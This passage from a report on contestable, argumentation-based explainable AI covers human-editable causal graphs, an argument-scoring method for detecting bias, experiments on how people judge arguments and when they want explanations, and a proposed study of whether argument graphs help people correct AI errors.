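where θ₁ to θₕ are the network's weights from feature i to the first layer of neurons used to predict k. The software draws an arrow from i to k if wᵢₖ is larger than wₖᵢ and above a chosen threshold. If a person deletes the arrow, the software sets those weights to zero and retrains the rest. The person can then inspect the new graph and object again.

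The main demonstration used the Adult dataset, US census records from which the network predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. The first graph had income causing age and sex. Russo and Toni deleted such arrows, on the assumption that nothing else in the data can cause a person's age, sex, race or native country. These are the results with 20,000 training examples (AUC is the chance that the network ranks a random high earner above a random low earner):

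| Network | Links | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| CASTLE, unrestricted | 210 | 0.76 |
| Common-sense restrictions only | 116 | 0.77 |
| Weak links removed automatically | 46 | 0.86 |
| Weak links removed, then implausible ones deleted | 30 | 0.86 |

The improvement came from the automatic step. Deleting the implausible arrows made the graph more sensible but left the AUC unchanged at all seven sample sizes. This is unsurprising, since the deleted arrows pointed to features such as age and sex and so played no direct part in predicting income. The experiment shows that people can correct the graph without reducing accuracy, but not that their corrections improve the decisions.

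Automatically removing links did not always help. On a credit-risk dataset, it cut their number from 552 to 85, and the AUC fell by at most 0.01. On Californian house prices, it reduced the error from 7.05 to 2.94 with 100 training examples, but raised it from 0.66 to 1.02 with 20,000.

Once a link is removed, the network cannot use that feature directly to predict the other, which is a firmer guarantee than an after-the-fact explanation can give. But the network may still get the same information from another feature. In the Adult data, for example, a person's sex is often clear from the "relationship" column, which includes "husband" and "wife". The remaining arrows are also not necessarily true causes, since the software infers them from the network's weights. The authors acted as the experts themselves and left studies with real experts to future work.

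Russo's later work uses argumentation. In the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2024), Russo describes a plan to combine several discovery methods and human judgement in a debate about causes and effects, partly because statistical evidence about causes can be inconsistent. *Argumentative Causal Discovery* (Russo, Rapberger and Toni, 2024) uses assumption-based argumentation to work out causal graphs from data. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2026), for which Russo had European Research Council funding, adds language models to this approach. *Optimal Correction Sets for Provable Redress of Contestable Causal Discovery* (2026) addresses guarantees about redress.

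### Comparing a person with similar people

A person who suspects discrimination usually has no access to the network's weights. In *Identifying Reasons for Bias*, Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu (2023) designed a method that needs only the classifier's decisions about a set of people, not its training data or a list of protected characteristics. The three work at King's, and the centre's grant funded the research.

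An argument is one recorded fact about a person, such as "race: Black". For someone who received a negative decision, the method finds the five people who differ from them on the fewest attributes. Every argument starts at 1. If one of the five received a positive decision, each fact about them attacks every fact about the first person on which the two differ. The strength of an attack, π, is the share of the five who have the attacking fact and also differ from the first person on the attribute under attack. The score of an argument is then

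s = 1 ÷ (1 + π₁s₁ + π₂s₂ + … + πₙsₙ)

where s₁ to sₙ are the scores of its attackers. The software repeats the calculation until the scores settle, and reports the fact with the lowest score as the main reason for the decision.

In the paper's example, the classifier predicts a low income for a Black local-government worker with a bachelor's degree, but a high income for five similar people, all white. Two of the five work in the private sector, and three have a different level of education. The formula gives about 0.48 for "local government", 0.39 for "bachelor's degree" and 0.29 for "Black", so the method reports race, which has the lowest value. This result is convincing here because one of the five differs from the worker only in race.

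The method can also give the wrong fact as the reason for a decision. Suppose a classifier uses only working hours and rejects a woman who works short hours. Of the five people most like her, it also rejects four men with short hours and accepts one man with long hours. Under the published definitions, "female" scores 0.45 and "short hours" 0.71, so the method reports her sex as the reason. The error arises because the strength of an attack counts everyone among the five who differs from her, including those who got the same decision.

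Waller and colleagues applied the method to 7,252 people in the Adult data for whom a simple classifier had predicted a low income. In 70% of cases all five similar people had the same prediction, so there was nothing to report. "Female" was among the lowest-scoring facts in 8.2% of cases and "male" in 1.8%. The figures for "Black" and "white" were 3.4% and 1.2%, although the data contain about nine times as many white people as Black people. On a bank marketing dataset, being under 25 or over 60 was among the lowest-scoring facts in 8.9% of cases, and being middle-aged in 1.1%.

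These figures match known imbalances in the data but do not show that the method is right about any individual. For a stricter test, the researchers added a random attribute to the Adult data and made it alone determine the decision. The method listed that attribute among the lowest-scoring facts whenever at least one of the five similar people had a different decision. Mistakes like the one about working hours did not displace it, so they may be rare in practice, or the software may count differently from the published definition. The test was also easy, because real classifiers rarely depend on a single attribute.

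Even so, the method found nothing in 43.6% of cases, because all five similar people had been turned down for the same planted reason. Comparing each person with 15 others reduced this to 14.7%, but meant including people who were less similar. *Argumentative Debates for Transparent Bias Detection* (2025) addresses the problem by comparing groups as well as individuals. It gives the claim that a group is disadvantaged a base score of 0, then uses as arguments the success rates of that group and of everyone else in a neighbourhood of similar people. Further arguments can cast doubt on that evidence or bring in other neighbourhoods, so this approach may still detect a pattern that is invisible among one person's closest matches.

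## Testing whether explanations help people

Most tests so far have not involved users. When a method needed a person's input, the researchers simulated it or supplied it themselves. Such tests can show that a method works as designed, but not that it would help anyone outside the research team.

A study with real participants can ask several different things:

- Do people judge arguments as the formulas do?
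- Do they want an explanation at that moment?
- Do they understand it?
- Can they use it to correct real errors?
- Do they make better decisions as a result?

A good result on one of these questions is weak evidence of a good result on the others. For instance, people may like an explanation but be no better at spotting mistakes with it. In their user research, the centre's students and Toni's group have mostly studied how people judge arguments and which explanations they prefer.

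### Do people judge arguments as the formulas do?

Someone who edits an argument graph will expect the scores to respond in a sensible way, and what seems sensible to a person may differ from what the formula does. Reinstatement is a simple case for comparing the two. An argument loses standing when a second argument attacks it, and regains standing when a third attacks the second. Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen (2021), in *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*, used examples like this one:

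- A: The battery of Alex's car is not working, so the car will halt.
- B: Alex's car got a new battery today, so the battery is working.
- C: The garage was closed today, so the car did not get a new battery.

Formal rules differ on how far A recovers. The all-or-nothing rule in Jacob and colleagues' image classifier would accept A completely, because C defeats B and nothing attacks C. DF-QuAD restores A only partly, unless C has a strength of 1. If all three arguments have a base score of 0.8, A's strength falls from 0.8 to 0.16 when B attacks it, and rises to 0.672 when C attacks B.

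An earlier experiment with 20 participants found that people's confidence also recovers only partly, and some researchers have cited it in support of graded formulas. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues repeated the experiment online with 130 volunteers, 103 of whom finished. Each volunteer read four sets of arguments, one argument at a time, and rated A's conclusion on a seven-point scale from "certainly false" to "certainly true". The average rating was 5.61 after A alone and 5.21 after all three arguments. The drop is small but statistically significant and closely matches the earlier result.

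Two further experiments, each with another 130 volunteers, tested possible causes. The first tested whether people hold back their own objections until the experimenter raises one. If they do, showing all three arguments at once should have produced higher ratings, but the average was 5.12, not significantly different from 5.21. In the second, participants first read the general rules behind each example, such as the rule that a car will halt if its battery is not working. Their ratings were higher throughout, but still fell by a similar amount between A alone and all three arguments.

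People's ratings therefore follow the same pattern as DF-QuAD's scores, but this is weak support for the formula. The participants did not rate B and C separately, so there is no way to calculate what DF-QuAD would have predicted for them. They may also have had a different graph in mind. A depends on the battery being dead and B's conclusion is that it works, so a reader could take the two as attacking each other. A would then be only one of two defensible positions, and a lower rating would make sense. An experiment by Cramer and Guillaume, which the paper cites, found that some people do read the examples this way.

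Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues also doubt that such findings should decide how a formula works. People often reason badly about probability, but this is not generally considered a reason to change probability theory. The findings are more useful for designing an interface, since they can indicate where a score is likely to surprise users.

Other experiments suggest that how well formulas match people's judgements depends on the formula and the task. The technical report of *Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks* (2019) compared people's judgements with six all-or-nothing rules. CF2 and the cautious "grounded" rule, which accepts as few arguments as possible, predicted the judgements significantly better than the other four. In an experiment presented at a 2024 workshop, a diagram of the graph made no significant difference to how well participants' judgements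 followed the reinstatement principle, and the researchers suggested that people need instruction to benefit from one.

The reinstatement experiments began outside the centre, in a master's thesis at Utrecht University by Bezou Vrakatseli (2021), who later joined the centre as a doctoral student. A further version, *Experimental evaluation of gradual argument acceptability semantics*, followed in 2024. King's College London lists her doctoral thesis as *Debating Ethics: Using Natural Language Datasets to Support Human and AI Debate*. According to her profile on the centre's website, the project analyses philosophical debates on moral issues by the type of argument they use. It aims to produce a collection of texts from which software can learn to extract arguments, and eventually to improve the reasoning in dialogues between people and AI systems.

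### When people want an explanation

Lennart Wachowiak studied when robots should give explanations, and which ones, for a PhD at the centre between 2021 and 2026. Any explanation system has to decide when to interrupt, so this work is relevant here even though it does not use argument graphs.

In *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?*, Wachowiak, Fenn and colleagues (2024) showed 186 participants 16 videos of people and robots. The videos covered seven types of situation, from successful cooperation to errors and tasks the robot could not do. Participants then indicated whether the robot should communicate and how, with options that included explaining why it had acted as it did, apologising and asking for help. Explaining why was one of the two highest-rated responses in every type of situation except when the robot was acting normally and successfully. The other responses suited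 a much narrower range of situations. Participants' general attitude towards robots did not correlate significantly with their preferences.

Another group's study, *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025), had similar results. Its participants wanted explanations when a robot did something surprising, and preferred concise ones.

These results suggest that a system could show its reasons only when something seems to have gone wrong. That is riskier for automated decisions than for robots. Viewers can see a robot make an error in a video, but a wrong verdict on a medical claim looks like a right one. If people ask for reasons only when they are surprised, they will miss the mistakes that seem plausible.

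A robot could also try to work out when someone needs an explanation. *Predicting When and What to Explain From Multimodal Eye Tracking and Task Signals* (2025) describes how Wachowiak trained software to do this with data from a virtual cooking game in which a person and an AI agent work together. The software predicts whether the person is confused, which calls for help with the task, or the agent is making errors, which calls for an explanation of its decisions.

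The Safe and Trusted AI CDT's *Lennart Wachowiak contributes to IEEE and Springer journals* (2025) explains that people looked more at the agent when it made mistakes, and looked around the kitchen when they did not know what to do next. The best version of the software used three to five seconds of data at a time, and relied more on where people were looking than on information about the task. The software needs training data from each new setting, which takes a lot of work to collect, so Wachowiak also tried general-purpose vision-language models with no special training. These models watched videos of people with robots, and were poor at choosing when to explain and how to communicate.

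Confusion is a reasonable sign that someone needs help, but predicting it accurately does not guarantee that the explanation will clear it up. The approach also depends on a visible reaction, so it has the same weakness with mistakes that nobody notices.

### What people prefer and what they understand

Toni's group has tested argument-based explanations with users, in work that the centre did not fund. *Argumentative explanations for interactive recommendations* (Rago, Cocarascu and colleagues, 2021) describes a recommender system that draws its explanations from a graph of reasons for and against each item. The same graph can produce explanations that vary in content and format. Users can question a recommendation, and their feedback can change later ones.

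In user studies that varied the explanations, participants generally preferred more information, but their tastes differed. The authors conclude that a system should adapt its explanations to each user. Their argument that feedback improves the recommendations is theoretical, so the studies give more evidence about what people like than about whether they can correct the system.

The preference for more information seems to conflict with the preference for concise explanations from robots. The difference may come from the setting, since someone browsing recommendations has more time to read than someone working beside a robot. An argument graph can in principle satisfy both preferences by showing the strongest reasons first and the rest on request.

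Preference and trust are poor substitutes for understanding. In another team's study of a review-based recommender, more interactive explanations increased users' trust and their ratings of the explanations' quality. Whether that is a benefit depends on how often the system is right. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 healthcare study that measured comprehension as well as trust and found that the explanation's format affected both. Two systems could therefore present the same arguments in different formats and leave people with different levels of understanding.

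Explanations written by language models tend to read well whether or not they are right. In *Explain the Flag* (2026), 18 annotators rated explanations of why a text was hate speech, some written by Claude and others by Llama-based models. They scored content and fluency separately. When a model had misclassified a text, the annotators gave its explanation a lower score for content, but the writing could still be acceptable. The most common complaints were irrelevant information and wordiness.

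The annotators marked down the explanations of wrong answers, which is encouraging. But they had also helped to create the test data, so they were better placed to notice an error than an ordinary user. Ordinary users may also miss errors in the arguments of argumentative LLMs, since a language model writes those too. A graph separates the arguments and gives each a score, which may make a bad one easier to find, but the precise score may also make it look more authoritative.

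### Can people correct real errors?

Neither the paper on argumentative LLMs nor the one on ArgEval includes a user study. The mathematical guarantees cannot replace one, because they hold for bad edits as well as good ones. The graph will improve decisions only if people make more good edits than bad ones, which has to be measured.

Vasileiou and colleagues, who include Toni, acknowledge that much of this work remains to be done. They set out four questions for systems of this kind:

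- Does the system save time, or does checking and correcting the arguments take longer than working alone?
- Do people and AI together make fewer errors, and give sounder justifications, than either does alone?
- How easily can people find and correct mistakes, and do the corrections carry through to the conclusion?
- Does the system reduce mental effort or add to it?

They note that researchers have methods for evaluating how people work with AI, but call adapting these methods to contestable argumentation systems "a big open challenge". They also warn that an AI system can cause over-reliance or needless scepticism. A study that counted only corrected errors would miss needless scepticism, because a participant who distrusted everything would score well.

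### A design for the missing test

A direct test would give people a set of decisions that includes known errors, and compare how well they judge them with and without the argument graph. The set might contain 40 verdicts from an argumentative LLM, 28 right and 12 wrong, on medical claims that medical students can reason about but would not know by heart. The errors should be ones the system made, since invented errors might be easier to spot. Participants would know that some verdicts were wrong, but not how many.

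The researchers would assign participants at random to one of four groups:

| Group | What participants see |
|---|---|
| Unaided | The claim only |
| Verdict | The claim and the system's verdict |
| Text | The verdict and the arguments as ordinary prose |
| Graph | The verdict and the same arguments as a graph, with scores that participants can edit |

The most important comparison for the case for argumentation is between the graph group and the text group. The graph group might do better than the verdict group simply because it had some arguments to read, so only a comparison with the text group would show whether the links, scores and editing add anything. The graph group would need some practice first, given the evidence that a diagram alone may not help.

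The main measures would be errors corrected, correct verdicts wrongly changed, and time taken. Suppose that people with the graph correct 9 of the 12 errors on average but overturn 7 of the 28 correct verdicts, while people with the text correct 6 errors and overturn 1 correct verdict. The graph group corrects more errors but ends with 30 right answers out of 40, against 33 for the text group. Comparing both groups' times with the unaided group's would show whether checking the system's work is quicker than doing the task from scratch.

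The researchers should record each participant's own final answer as well as the verdict that the edited graph produces. The two can differ because under DF-QuAD a justified edit can leave the verdict unchanged. If they often differed, people would be reaching the right answer even when the formula did not.

The study would not have to be very large. Suppose the text group corrects 50% of the errors and the graph group 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about 385 judgements of wrong verdicts per group, or 33 people judging 12 each. That assumes the judgements are independent, but some people are better at finding errors than others, so about 70 people per group would be safer.

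ArgEval would need an extra stage, because its corrections also affect later cases. Oncologists could correct the general graphs while looking at one set of patients, without seeing the reference labels. The researchers would then run the corrected system on a different set of patients and count how many recommendations changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong.
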